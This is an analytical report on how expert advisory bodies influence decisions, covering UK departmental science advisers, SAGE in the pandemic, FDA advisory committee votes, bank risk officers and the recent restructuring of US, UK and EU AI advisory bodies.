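| Home Office | Full-time civil servant with an academic background | 17, including 2 with the home secretary |
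| Education | Full-time civil servant, also director of research | 16 |
| Work and Pensions | Full-time civil servant, also director for health, work and wellbeing | 68 |

The adviser at Work and Pensions met ministers far more often than the others, probably in part because he was also running one of their policies. That role would also have made it awkward for him to tell them the policy was failing. Lord Willis raised the same problem about the Treasury, whose adviser had also been in charge of public spending.

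Placing advisers inside departments did not guarantee that they heard about plans early, which is supposed to be the main advantage of embedding them. UK Parliament's *Strengthening the role of Chief Scientific Advisers* (2012) describes evidence to a committee that a former Home Office adviser first learned of the plan for identity cards from the *Today* programme on BBC radio. The government had announced the policy before he could warn anyone about error margins in biometric tests. A former adviser to the business and transport departments could not get engineering advice into the discussions on offshore wind. Another departmental adviser could not recall ever meeting her secretary of state.

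### Outsiders and insiders

David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist, was chief scientific adviser at the energy department when a Lords inquiry asked him about nuclear research. His answers differed from those of a departmental official who had testified earlier. According to Lord Jenkin, the official complained that MacKay had made him look foolish, and the permanent secretary told MacKay he had spoken out of turn. MacKay later told a separate inquiry, into scientific advisers, that he used to give frank views in public but now expressed them strongly within the department, where he felt people listened to him.

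Jenkin thought that the reprimand had silenced MacKay, but MacKay said he did the job best if he kept ministers' confidence. He had a reputation and a career outside government, so worry about civil service promotion does not explain his caution very well, but an outsider still depends on the department for information and invitations.

Career officials may be even more cautious. One told the committee that the evidence behind a major policy had not changed after the election, but that ministers had been given different parts of it. Lord Krebs, the committee's chairman, thought people whose careers did not depend on the civil service would be more willing to report inconvenient facts, though he conceded that recruiting them would not guarantee independence.

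The committee made 19 recommendations. It wanted departments to recruit advisers from outside the civil service, for three years at a time and at least three days a week. Advisers would rank at least as high as directors general, who are one grade below permanent secretary. They would also have direct access to ministers, a budget, a seat on the departmental board and a formal part in signing off policy papers for ministers. This sign-off could have worked as a kind of mandatory referral inside each department.

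The government replied on 11 May 2012, according to UK Parliament's *Chief Scientific Advisers* (2012). Krebs counted only eight recommendations that the government had accepted unequivocally. It refused to exclude internal candidates or to guarantee board seats and the higher rank, though it agreed that no department should appoint an adviser below the grade of director. Lord Gardiner, speaking for the government in the October debate, said that boards met too rarely and were too removed from daily policy to be the best place to influence it. May called this a typical civil service response. Gardiner may have been partly right, because the advisers who missed the decisions on identity cards and wind power had needed to be in the working meetings.

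The government conceded more on the link between departmental advisers and the centre. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser would advise on every appointment, expect to sit on the selection panel and contribute to each adviser's annual performance review. If officials kept an adviser out of policy discussions, the adviser could complain to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser as well as to the permanent secretary. This gave advisers something like a second reporting line, which made them less dependent on their departments while they stayed inside them.

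Research Professional News' *Chief scientists are not superheroes* (2013) argues that the Lords committee wrongly assumed that a heroic adviser with special influence could keep science separate from politics. It argues that the committee's proposals would make scientific advice more political and the government less accountable.

The environment department is a useful test because it had one of the two highest ratings on CaSE's scorecard and an adviser whom Krebs described as senior and independent. Krebs still thought its plan to cull badgers to control tuberculosis in cattle made no scientific sense. Other scientists disagreed with him, and Gardiner said that ministers had heard about the uncertainties. If Krebs was right, the adviser had access but too little influence. John Beddington, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had the same problem at the centre. He named the government's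 continued spending on homeopathy as his greatest failure.

### What changed after 2012

Official guidance later moved towards the committee's position on board seats. In January 2020, the Government Office for Science's *Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials* said that departmental advisers were "expected to be members" of executive boards. A later version, *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their officials*, tells departments to ensure membership "where appropriate", which gives them more room to refuse. Both versions say that advisers typically work at director or director general level, so the higher grade the Lords wanted did not become standard.

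The guidance contains little about how much departments used their advisers. In 2019, seven years after the Lords report, a government review still recommended making greater use of them. The UK Government's *A review of Government Science Capability* (2024) reports that departments had since carried out many of the 2019 review's 15 recommendations and that scientific capability had improved, but this is the government's assessment of itself.

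The Ministry of Defence, whose decision to downgrade the post helped prompt the Lords inquiry, now gives its adviser considerable resources. *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2025), the transcript of a January 2025 hearing with the ministry's scientists, puts the adviser's core budget at about £500 million, roughly 15% of the ministry's research and development spending. About 60 more scientific advisers work in the ministry's commands and head office. The ministry has in effect built its own version of the national network, and it can pay to answer many of its questions itself without asking the centre.

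### How SAGE reached ministers

The Covid-19 pandemic tested the centre and the network together. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Heather Hallett (2025), who chaired the public inquiry into the pandemic, describes SAGE's job as giving ministers a single source of scientific advice, expressed as a consensus across disciplines. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired SAGE from its first meeting on 22 January 2020, with England's Chief Medical Officer, Christopher Whitty, as co-chair. SAGE was meant for short emergencies, but it had met 105 times by February 2022, and more than 350 scientists had contributed.

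Departmental advisers strengthened the centre in this case. Several served on SAGE or its subgroups, and they supported Vallance and Whitty in other ways. Departments and agencies also sent observers, who could ask questions but not join the debate. SAGE expected these observers to take its findings back to their organisations.

SAGE first reported through COBR, the government's emergency committee. In mid-March 2020 the government set up Ministerial Implementation Groups to handle different parts of the response. Vallance told the inquiry that scientific advice still went directly to regular meetings in Downing Street, but that it was less clear how it reached the new groups. In May the government replaced them with two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, and a Covid-19 taskforce. Vallance thought this simplified the system and that ministers asked better questions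 over time.

These months provide unusually good evidence of crowding-out because the prime minister, the chief adviser and the emergency stayed the same while the government changed its committees twice in about two months. The route for advice became less certain when ministerial groups multiplied and clearer when the government consolidated them. Ministers' dislike of SAGE's advice could not easily explain both changes. However, the account is mostly Vallance's, and ministers were also learning about the virus, which may be why some of their questions improved.

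The government also added new sources of technical advice. It created the Joint Biosecurity Centre in 2020 to analyse outbreak data, and made it part of the new UK Health Security Agency the following year. Hallett describes Frank Atherton, the Chief Medical Officer for Wales, combining the centre's information with SAGE papers and advice from the Welsh government's own technical advisers and economists before advising the Welsh Cabinet. SAGE continued to meet after the government set up both bodies, so neither replaced it outright. It is harder to tell whether ministers in London relied on SAGE less because of them.

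### The questions SAGE received

Scientists needed to know what ministers wanted to achieve. Graham Medley, who chaired SAGE's modelling subgroup, told the inquiry that the government had not shared its policies with the modellers or explained what outcome would count as success. He said this had limited how much the group could help, according to openDemocracy. Departmental advisers could have passed some of this information to SAGE, but only if their departments had told them and ministers had settled on an aim.

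SAGE's practice of giving one consensus view also raised the concern that ministers would not hear about disagreements. A submission on the website of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argues that consensus meant accurately summarising what scientists knew and how uncertain they were, and did not require anyone to suppress dissent. Many participants described robust debates.

But SAGE's debates mostly involved people its organisers could find quickly. The inquiry praised the quality of SAGE's advice but said that it recruited through existing networks and had no systematic way to ensure enough breadth, according to the summary reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Vallance later admitted, the BBC reported, that until mid-March 2020 scientists had wrongly thought they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections. Departmental advisers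 were poorly placed to catch such an error if they had formed their views in SAGE's meetings. The more closely these advisers work with the central group, the less they provide an independent check on it.

Ministers could also act without consulting scientists. Hallett found that Eat Out to Help Out, a restaurant subsidy in August 2020, was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice", according to the BBC. Rishi Sunak, who ran the Treasury, suggested the scheme, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, agreed to it. SAGE had been meeting for months and the simpler committee structure was already in place, but nobody sent the policy to the scientists. UK Parliament's *Government Chief Scientific Adviser and departmental Chief Scientific Advisers* (2025) lists letters that MPs and a Treasury minister exchanged about the Treasury's use of scientific advice as late as March 2025.

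*Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (*Contemporary Social Science*, 2022) argues more broadly that Britain had strong expertise and a sophisticated advisory system, but that government policy failed at critical times to take adequate account of the evidence. If so, better committees would have fixed only part of the problem.

### When in-house experts became substitutes

The clearest case of substitution was in behavioural science, on which a SAGE subgroup called SPI-B gave independent advice. Its predecessor had also covered communications, but in February 2020 the government removed them from the group's remit because it considered them an operational matter. Hallett thought this confused the wording of public messages, which was the government's business, with the science of how people would respond to them.

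The Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street had their own behavioural and communications teams. Hallett found that this sometimes led to fragmented work, tension between the teams and too little use of SPI-B. It was also unclear who was accountable for some advice, such as the claim that people would tire of restrictions, known as "behavioural fatigue". She recommended that the bodies have clear roles in future. The in-house teams had the advantage of working close to decision-makers, and they covered much of the same subject as the council's experts.

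In Northern Ireland, the Chief Medical Officer, Michael McBride, belonged to the health department's management and was responsible for public health policy as well as medical advice. He told the inquiry that he seemed to be wearing "two hats" but maintained that his professional advice was independent. Northern Ireland had no chief scientific adviser for the whole government, and Hallett found it difficult to see how McBride could advise the Executive, its power-sharing cabinet, without his department's interests affecting his advice. She thought an independent source of medical advice might have helped ministers from other departments understand the danger and plan for it sooner.

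Hallett recommended making McBride's post independent and removing its managerial duties. The Executive had already created the post of Chief Scientific and Technology Adviser in June 2024. This adviser will chair a network that gives the Executive collective advice.

Being on the government's staff was not necessarily a problem. Atherton worked for the Welsh government but said he had a high degree of independence. From March 2020 he regularly briefed the Welsh Cabinet in person, and his written advice was later included in its papers, so ministers outside the health department could hear and read his advice directly.

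An embedded adviser can also lack access to decision-makers because another adviser has it instead. In Scotland, David Crossman, the government's chief scientist for health, reported to the Chief Medical Officer and had no part in the pandemic response until March 2020. He was sometimes unsure where he fitted in, and he doubted that pressing his concerns harder would have had much effect. Wales had two chief scientific advisers, one general and one for health, and Hallett thought that unclear roles probably contributed to the mistaken assumption in London about which of them should represent Wales at SAGE.

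### What made the difference

Departmental advisers helped the centre when they regularly took part in its work and the centre had its own access to ministers. SAGE met both conditions in 2020. That access matters most when the department itself is the problem. During the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, the agriculture ministry was still using procedures based on experience more than 30 years old. David King, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, took the prime minister, Tony Blair, models that supported culling animals sooner, including on neighbouring farms. Blair's government adopted the plan and cases fell. May told the Lords that Krebs had assembled the experts before King took over, and that wider firebreaks and vaccination would have worked better. But neither account suggests that an adviser inside the ministry could have forced the change.

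In-house experts replaced the central group when both covered the same question and nobody had settled who should answer it, as happened with behavioural science. As Northern Ireland shows, an embedded adviser can dominate without displacing a central one if other ministers have nobody else to ask. Dependence on the department was a risk for full-time officials, who could be too close to the policies they judged, and MacKay's experience suggests that recruiting from outside does not remove it. A reporting line to the centre gives an adviser someone else to turn to, but it will not help with a plan that the department has kept from him.

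The UK government has since adopted part of this lesson. Its March 2026 reply to Hallett says that its crisis guidance now recommends two Cabinet committees by default, one for strategy and one for operations (UK Government, 2026). The chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will be invited to observe SAGE from the start of an emergency. The government also agrees that publishing advice is important, but would let the government of the day weigh the risks. During the pandemic, outsiders could use SAGE's published papers to compare its advice with what ministers did. The government had published 684 SAGE papers and minutes by 30 April 2021, according to its *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*, whereas in earlier emergencies it had waited until the incident was over.

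## What do the numbers show about consultation and reporting lines?

When an advisory body publishes its advice, as SAGE did during the pandemic, outsiders can count how often the decision-maker followed it. Researchers have done this for hundreds of votes by the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. Others have compared how banks fared in the 2008 financial crisis depending on whom their chief risk officers reported to. These studies depend less on advisers' memories than most of the evidence about PSAC does, but they cannot show what the decision-maker would have done without the advice.

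### Agreement and referral

The agreement rate is the share of a body's advice that the decision-maker follows. A high rate can reflect influence, but it can also occur because the body and the agency read the same evidence and reached the same conclusion separately, or because most of the cases were easy. An adviser who wants to stay useful may also guess what the agency is going to do and recommend it. A committee can also have influence that a count of its votes misses, as when officials drop a weak proposal because they expect the committee to object.

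The referral rate is the share of all decisions that an agency brings to its advisory body. The agreement rate is the share of those referred decisions on which the agency follows the body's advice. The referral rate can fall while the agreement rate rises. Suppose an agency makes 100 decisions a year. At first it refers 50 of them and follows the advice on 80% of those, or 40 decisions. Ten years later it refers only 10 and follows the advice on 90%, or nine decisions. The agreement rate has risen by ten percentage points, but the number of decisions on which the agency follows the body's advice has fallen by more than three quarters.

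A committee can keep its influence even when the agency consults it on fewer decisions. If the agency would have made 36 of the first 40 decisions the same way without advice, the committee changed four. It might have changed five of the later ten if those were the hardest questions of the year. Fewer referrals do harm when the agency stops asking about decisions that advice would have changed, so the effect depends largely on how the agency chooses which cases to refer.

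### How often the FDA follows a vote

The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Before deciding, it can consult one of its advisory committees, which are panels of outside medical and scientific experts with some patient, consumer and industry representatives. The committees usually vote, but like other federal advisory committees, they can only advise.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared committee votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with the FDA's later actions. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. In three quarters of those, it was stricter than its advisers, for example by turning down a drug they had supported.

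MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the FDA was stricter than its committees after 23% of favourable recommendations and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones, a small difference. A simple count of disagreements makes the FDA look much more cautious than its committees, mainly because they mostly voted yes, which gave it more chances to be stricter.

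The FDA disagreed with its advisory committees on nearly half of the votes about safety measures, compared with about a fifth of other votes. At 27 of the meetings, the committee considered a step such as adding a warning to a product's label or withdrawing the product. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA departed from the committee's view in 13 of these cases, and that in 12 of those 13 it failed to take a safety action within a year. These votes are the closest in the data to a safety council's warnings, though 27 is a small sample.

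The FDA also went against its committees' advice more often when their votes were close. It may give more weight to a united committee, or unanimous votes may come in easy cases, where it would have made the same decision without their advice. Zhang told Brennan that a key limitation was having to reduce each meeting to a single question, which leaves out the hesitation members express along with their votes.

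Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covered 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with a later FDA action, 262 (88%) matched. The rate was lowest in 2014, at 73%, and showed no clear trend.

Daval's team found agreement in 23 of 26 cases involving safety actions, far more than Zhang's team did. Part of the gap may be because Zhang's team gave the FDA one year to act, while Daval's counted anything it had done by November 2022. A warning label that arrives three years late, while patients keep taking the drug, counts as disagreement in Zhang's study and agreement in Daval's.

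Time also changes the picture for new drugs.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA's decision matched after one year | FDA's decision matched by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The later column leaves out eight votes that were replaced by a second vote on the same drug. After one year, the FDA had followed favourable and unfavourable votes about equally often. It then kept approving drugs from both groups, so a third of the drugs that committees had voted against eventually reached the market. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

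Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher, saw the asymmetry as a sign that the FDA had been looking for reasons to approve drugs. Craven (2023), in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says*, quotes her suggestion that the FDA was really asking the committees what was "preventing this drug from being approved right now". The one-year figures weaken this interpretation, because a company may have produced better evidence by the time the FDA approved its drug.

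A committee's vote against approval can be a request to wait for more evidence. Advisers voted to defer a decision on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until a trial finished, and the FDA waited for the results before approving it. Advisers also wanted to wait for trial results on two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results were available. A simple count of approvals against advice includes all three, even though the FDA waited as advised on pembrolizumab.

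Daval and colleagues' stronger criticism is that the FDA usually did not reconvene a committee between its no vote and the drug's approval, so the members never advised on the new data. When the FDA did ask a second time, six committees changed their votes from no to yes, which suggests that going back to the advisers need not have blocked a good drug.

### Fewer drugs reach a committee

An earlier study by Daval's group, published in *Health Affairs* in 2022, examined 482 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2021. Advisory committees had reviewed 114 of them, or 24%, according to Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that the yearly share fell from 55% in 2010 and 59% in 2011 to 8% in 2020 and 6% in 2021.

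Of the approved drugs that went to a committee, 91% had received a favourable vote. If that share was the same in both years, about 54 of every 100 drugs approved in 2011 had a committee's support, compared with about five of every 100 in 2021. The rate at which the FDA followed its committees' advice was roughly steady over the same period, so that rate alone does not show how much less often the agency consulted them.

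However, the study left out drugs that the FDA refused, and a committee's objections may have mattered most in some of those cases. The 2023 study counted meetings whether or not the drug won approval, and it found a smaller but still large decline. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and meetings that voted on a new drug fell from 26 to 8.

Daval and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the fall in referrals. The meetings take a lot of time and effort, and the FDA may have become more selective. It may also rely more on industry experts or on its own reviewers. In the latter case, in-house staff would have taken over work from the outside committee, much as the NRC's engineers did from the reactor committee. The pandemic explains less, because the FDA could meet by video and referrals had already been falling for years.

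A less innocent possibility is that the FDA avoids asking its advisory committees when it expects a "no". Daval raised this concern in Endpoints News' *Where did all the FDA adcomms go?*, though he said the reason was hard to know. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the FDA, presents the decline in meetings as evidence that the agency chooses strategically when to seek outside advice. Meeting counts are consistent with that view but cannot establish the agency's motive.

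The agreement rate does not settle the matter either. If the FDA had sent only the hardest cases to its committees, split votes and disagreement would probably have become more common. If it had avoided consulting them when it expected objections, agreement should have risen. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* reports that a study by 3D Communications did find a rise since 2015, and only six approvals against a committee's vote in six years. But that number is low partly because committees were voting on so few drugs.

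The FDA can also influence the advice it gets by choosing whom to ask. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* that committees usually combine permanent members with temporary ones, who are chosen for their expertise to vote at particular meetings. This is a sensible way to get a specialist in a rare disease. It also gives the agency some scope to arrange a favourable panel, which Daval and colleagues list as a possible explanation for high agreement.

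Going by Public Citizen's description, US law seems to require the FDA either to refer a new kind of drug to a committee or to summarise in writing why it did not. In practice the FDA has given only a "broad rationale", according to Craven, and Daval told Endpoints News that the agency does not have to explain the decision. His group wants the agency to publish criteria for referral in advance, so that outsiders could check each decision against them.

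The FDA also rarely explains why it disagrees with a committee. One exception was aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug it approved in 2021 after the committee voted almost unanimously against it. The public reaction was fierce, and the FDA published a detailed rebuttal of the committee's concerns. Aaron Kesselheim, one of Daval's co-authors, had resigned from that committee in protest, according to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say*. The research group therefore has a stake in the argument, although others can check its counts against the public minutes.

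### The committees in 2025 and 2026

Doubts inside the FDA about its advisory committees predate the second Trump administration. In February 2023 the commissioner, Robert Califf, said that the committees' purpose was "not to produce gladiator votes" and that civil servants should decide on approvals, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. Fewer votes would also make the agreement rate less informative, because a discussion without a vote is harder to compare with the agency's decision.

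The committees met even less often in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven meetings, down from an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Jefferies evidently counts fewer kinds of meeting than Daval's group, so the two sets of figures can't be combined. The FDA went against three of the seven votes, or 43%, up from 16% in 2020–24. With only seven votes, one decision changes the rate by 14 percentage points, so the drop in meetings is much better evidence of a change than the rise in disagreement.

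In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said of committee meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed." He called them redundant and a lot of work for both the company and the agency. He later seemed to soften these remarks, and he left in November. The FDA held no drug-related committee meeting between July 2025 and 30 April 2026.

A senior FDA official told reporters that advisory committee meetings were slow and costly, that companies spent heavily on choosing public speakers, and that some panellists had not done the reading, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought*. If he is right, a referral may add little. But better preparation could fix some of these faults, and the FDA's own staffing made others worse. BioSpace quotes an insider who blamed a hiring freeze for keeping temporary experts off a cancer panel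 in May 2025.

McKenzie reports in *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* that when the meetings resumed, the cancer committee voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7–1 for a new use of another. In an earlier BioSpace story by Tristan Manalac, a consultant attributes the long gap partly to leadership turnover, since meetings need planning and steady leadership. The drug centre had had five heads in 16 months. By December 2026, the FDA again had an acting commissioner, according to Gardner (2026) in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*. Turnover could reduce consultation even if nobody at the FDA objected to the advice.

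The FDA also tried a different format in 2025, convening expert panels on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics told BioSpace that the panels were one-sided. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite thin evidence that they were safe or effective. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) calls the vote a victory for the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. If the FDA follows the vote, a future study would count the decision as the agency agreeing with its advisers, even though the panel's advice matched what the health secretary already wanted.

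### To whom the bank's risk officer reports

A bank's chief risk officer watches for loans and trades that could cause large losses. Like an embedded adviser in a government department, the officer may answer to the person whose plans need checking. Large banks had different reporting lines before the 2008 crisis, so researchers could ask whether banks whose risk officer reported to the board did better during the crisis.

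Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared how US banks managed risk in 2006 with the banks' results from July 2007 to December 2008. They had basic data on 372 banks but information on reporting lines for only 85, mostly larger ones. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these 85 banks and to the chief executive at six.

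On average, $100 of shares in the 85 banks fell to about $74 over the 18 months. In the paper's estimates, which adjust for size, capital and other differences, the final value was about $24 higher at banks with a reporting line to the board and about $28 lower at banks with a line to the chief executive. Other versions of the calculation gave differences of up to $33 and $37, respectively. Return on equity over 2007 and 2008 followed the same pattern. In the fuller version of that calculation, it was 9.5 percentage points higher with a line to the board and 16.6 points lower with a line to the chief executive.

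Taken literally, these estimates mean that having the officer report to the board instead of the chief executive would have saved a typical bank $52 per $100 of shares, twice what the average bank lost. It is hard to believe that a reporting line alone could make that much difference. With only seven banks in one group and six in the other, a couple of unusual cases could change the result substantially. Reporting to the board may well help, but these estimates are not a good guide to how much another organisation would gain.

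The paper also reports that a seat for the risk officer on the bank's executive board, similar to what the Lords committee had wanted for British departmental advisers, made no detectable difference to share returns. Having a separate risk committee was associated with worse returns, but each extra meeting a year was associated with better ones. On the paper's main estimate, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the worse returns, while the average committee met about four times.

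### Did cautious banks choose strong controls?

A cautious bank might both avoid risky mortgages and have its risk officer report to the board. It would then do well in a crisis even if nobody listened to the officer. Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting lines before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused them. But they concede that they had no statistical method for ruling out hidden differences between banks. They checked whether a bank's performance in the 1998 financial crisis, a rough sign of lasting habits, could explain the result. The estimates for reporting lines stayed about the same, though this test covered only 75 banks.

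In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored how much standing the risk function had within the company and how well the board oversaw risk. Their main measure of risk was the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days.

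Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls on their worst days during the crisis, fewer bad loans and better returns. But the study also found evidence that lasting differences in attitude to risk partly explained both the controls and the losses. Banks that had looked especially risky in 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade. If they had learned from the scare, one would expect them to have strengthened those functions more than other banks did, but they did not.

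To control for culture, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any constant difference in culture. A bank still tended to be safer in the year after its score was higher. But its culture might have changed, for example if new directors both cut risky lending and promoted the risk officer. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole relationship, but Ellul and Yerramilli say it is very difficult to separate the effects of culture and risk management. Their score also combines several features of risk management, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reporting line.

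They also found that a higher score went with better share returns in the crisis, but not in normal years. Shareholders may therefore see little reason to pay for a strong risk function before a crisis. Aebi and colleagues similarly warn that a more powerful risk officer may cost a bank some profit in good times. If so, the officer's standing will be hardest to defend during a boom, when warnings about risky loans would be most useful.

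The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the crisis, offers a cleaner test because it required large banks to have risk committees and chief risk officers, so banks that added them to comply had not chosen them out of caution. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, treats the law as a natural experiment. It also notes that the requirement might not reduce risk, because banks could comply while treating it as a nuisance. The experiment cannot show whether reporting to the board works better than reporting to the chief executive, because the chief risk officer was supposed to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee.

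## What has happened to governments' AI advisory bodies?

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required large banks to have risk committees. Governments have seldom placed a similar requirement on themselves for AI. In the United States and Britain, most official AI advisers owe their positions to a president or minister who can dismiss them. The European Union established its advisory bodies by law, but the officials they advise can legally ignore their advice.

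| Body | Legal basis | Advises or reports to | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Advisory Committee | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | The president and a White House AI office | First members in 2022; rests on statute |
| US AI Safety and Security Board | Homeland Security, under a 2023 executive order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Began in 2024; lost its members in January 2025 |
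| US Cyber Safety Review Board | 2021 executive order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Began in 2022; lost its members in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department decision | Commerce Department | Began in 2023; changed its name in 2025 and 2026 |
| White House AI adviser | The president's choice | The president | Changed hands in 2026 |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Charter of October 2026 | The president and his chief of staff | Has 120 days to report |
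| UK AI Council | Ministers' decision | Ministers | 2019 to 2023 |
| Advisory board of the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | Ministers' decision | The Centre and ministers | 2018 to 2023 |
| UK Frontier AI Taskforce | Ministers' decision | The prime minister and technology secretary | Became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | Technology department | Took its present name in February 2025 |
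| EU AI Office | Commission decision, then the AI Act | Part of the Commission | Began in 2024 |
| EU AI Board, advisory forum and scientific panel | AI Act of 2024 | The Commission; the Board and panel also help member states | The Act requires all three |

### Dismissed on the first day

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump's second term began, the acting secretary of homeland security dismissed every member of the department's advisory committees. He wrote that he wanted to end the misuse of resources and make national security the priority. One of these committees, the Cyber Safety Review Board, brought together officials and private experts to investigate major computer breaches, and was examining a Chinese operation against US telephone companies at the time. Another, the AI Safety and Security Board, was less than a year old and advised on the use of AI in power grids and other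 critical infrastructure. Its members had included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The change of president is the simplest explanation for these dismissals. A quarrel over AI does not explain them well, because the memo covered every committee in the department, including some that Congress had created. Rivalry does not explain them well either, because no other body had taken over the two boards' work. A statute might have obliged the department to appoint new members eventually, but it would not have prevented the dismissals.

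By statute, the National AI Advisory Committee must advise the president on AI research, competitiveness and related subjects, but the president need not ask for its views. In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing to prepare legislation renewing the Act that created the committee. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) lists one witness, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. When the administration wanted a report on AI risk that October, it asked PCAST, which exists only by executive order but whose members the president had picked.

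### A testing centre with three names

The AI Safety Institute came from the same Biden policy as the homeland security board, but it survived. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, to test advanced AI models. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he wanted the centre to be the industry's main contact in government.

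It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Some of the people stayed through these changes. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, headed safety at the center from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, according to Wiblin's introduction to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

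The centre's supporters worried that no law specifically authorised it. In March 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, urged Congress in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* to authorise the centre, partly to protect its mission from "political turnover". The institute also wanted Congress to give the centre more money and some leverage over other agencies.

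That leverage would have been useful in June, when Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified way of measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. They also had to design a voluntary scheme to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *AI+ Government* points out that the order gave the centre no role, although the centre had been testing models since the Biden administration.

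The centre appears to have been crowded out, but the agencies may have been chosen for their expertise, since the NSA has far more experience with classified cyber work than a standards laboratory. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the order also left out the National Security Council, which has traditionally coordinated policy on new technologies, while giving Kratsios a consulting or reviewing role in much of the work.

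### From one adviser to a task force

David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's first AI adviser, lost his central role because of an employment rule. He had served since the start of the term as a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work. When he had used them up in March 2026, he became co-chair of PCAST with Kratsios. Sacks said he could now make recommendations on a wider range of technologies, but according to *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026), he would be much further from power.

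On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as successor and made him chair of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired a US financial regulator, and Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent 'overregulation'* notes that he has no background in technology. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

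Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, gives the fullest list of the people involved:

| Role | People named |
|---|---|
| Chair | Clayton |
| Vice chairs | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office |
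| Members include | Vice President JD Vance; the defence and treasury secretaries, Pete Hegseth and Scott Bessent; Wiles and her deputy, Richard Walters |
| Outside participants | Sacks; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice |

The Force coordinates more than it advises, and several of its members can act on what they hear. Wiles is a member and also receives its reports, so its conclusions reach her directly. But Clayton and his vice chairs all have large organisations to run, and none of the listed members is an AI researcher.

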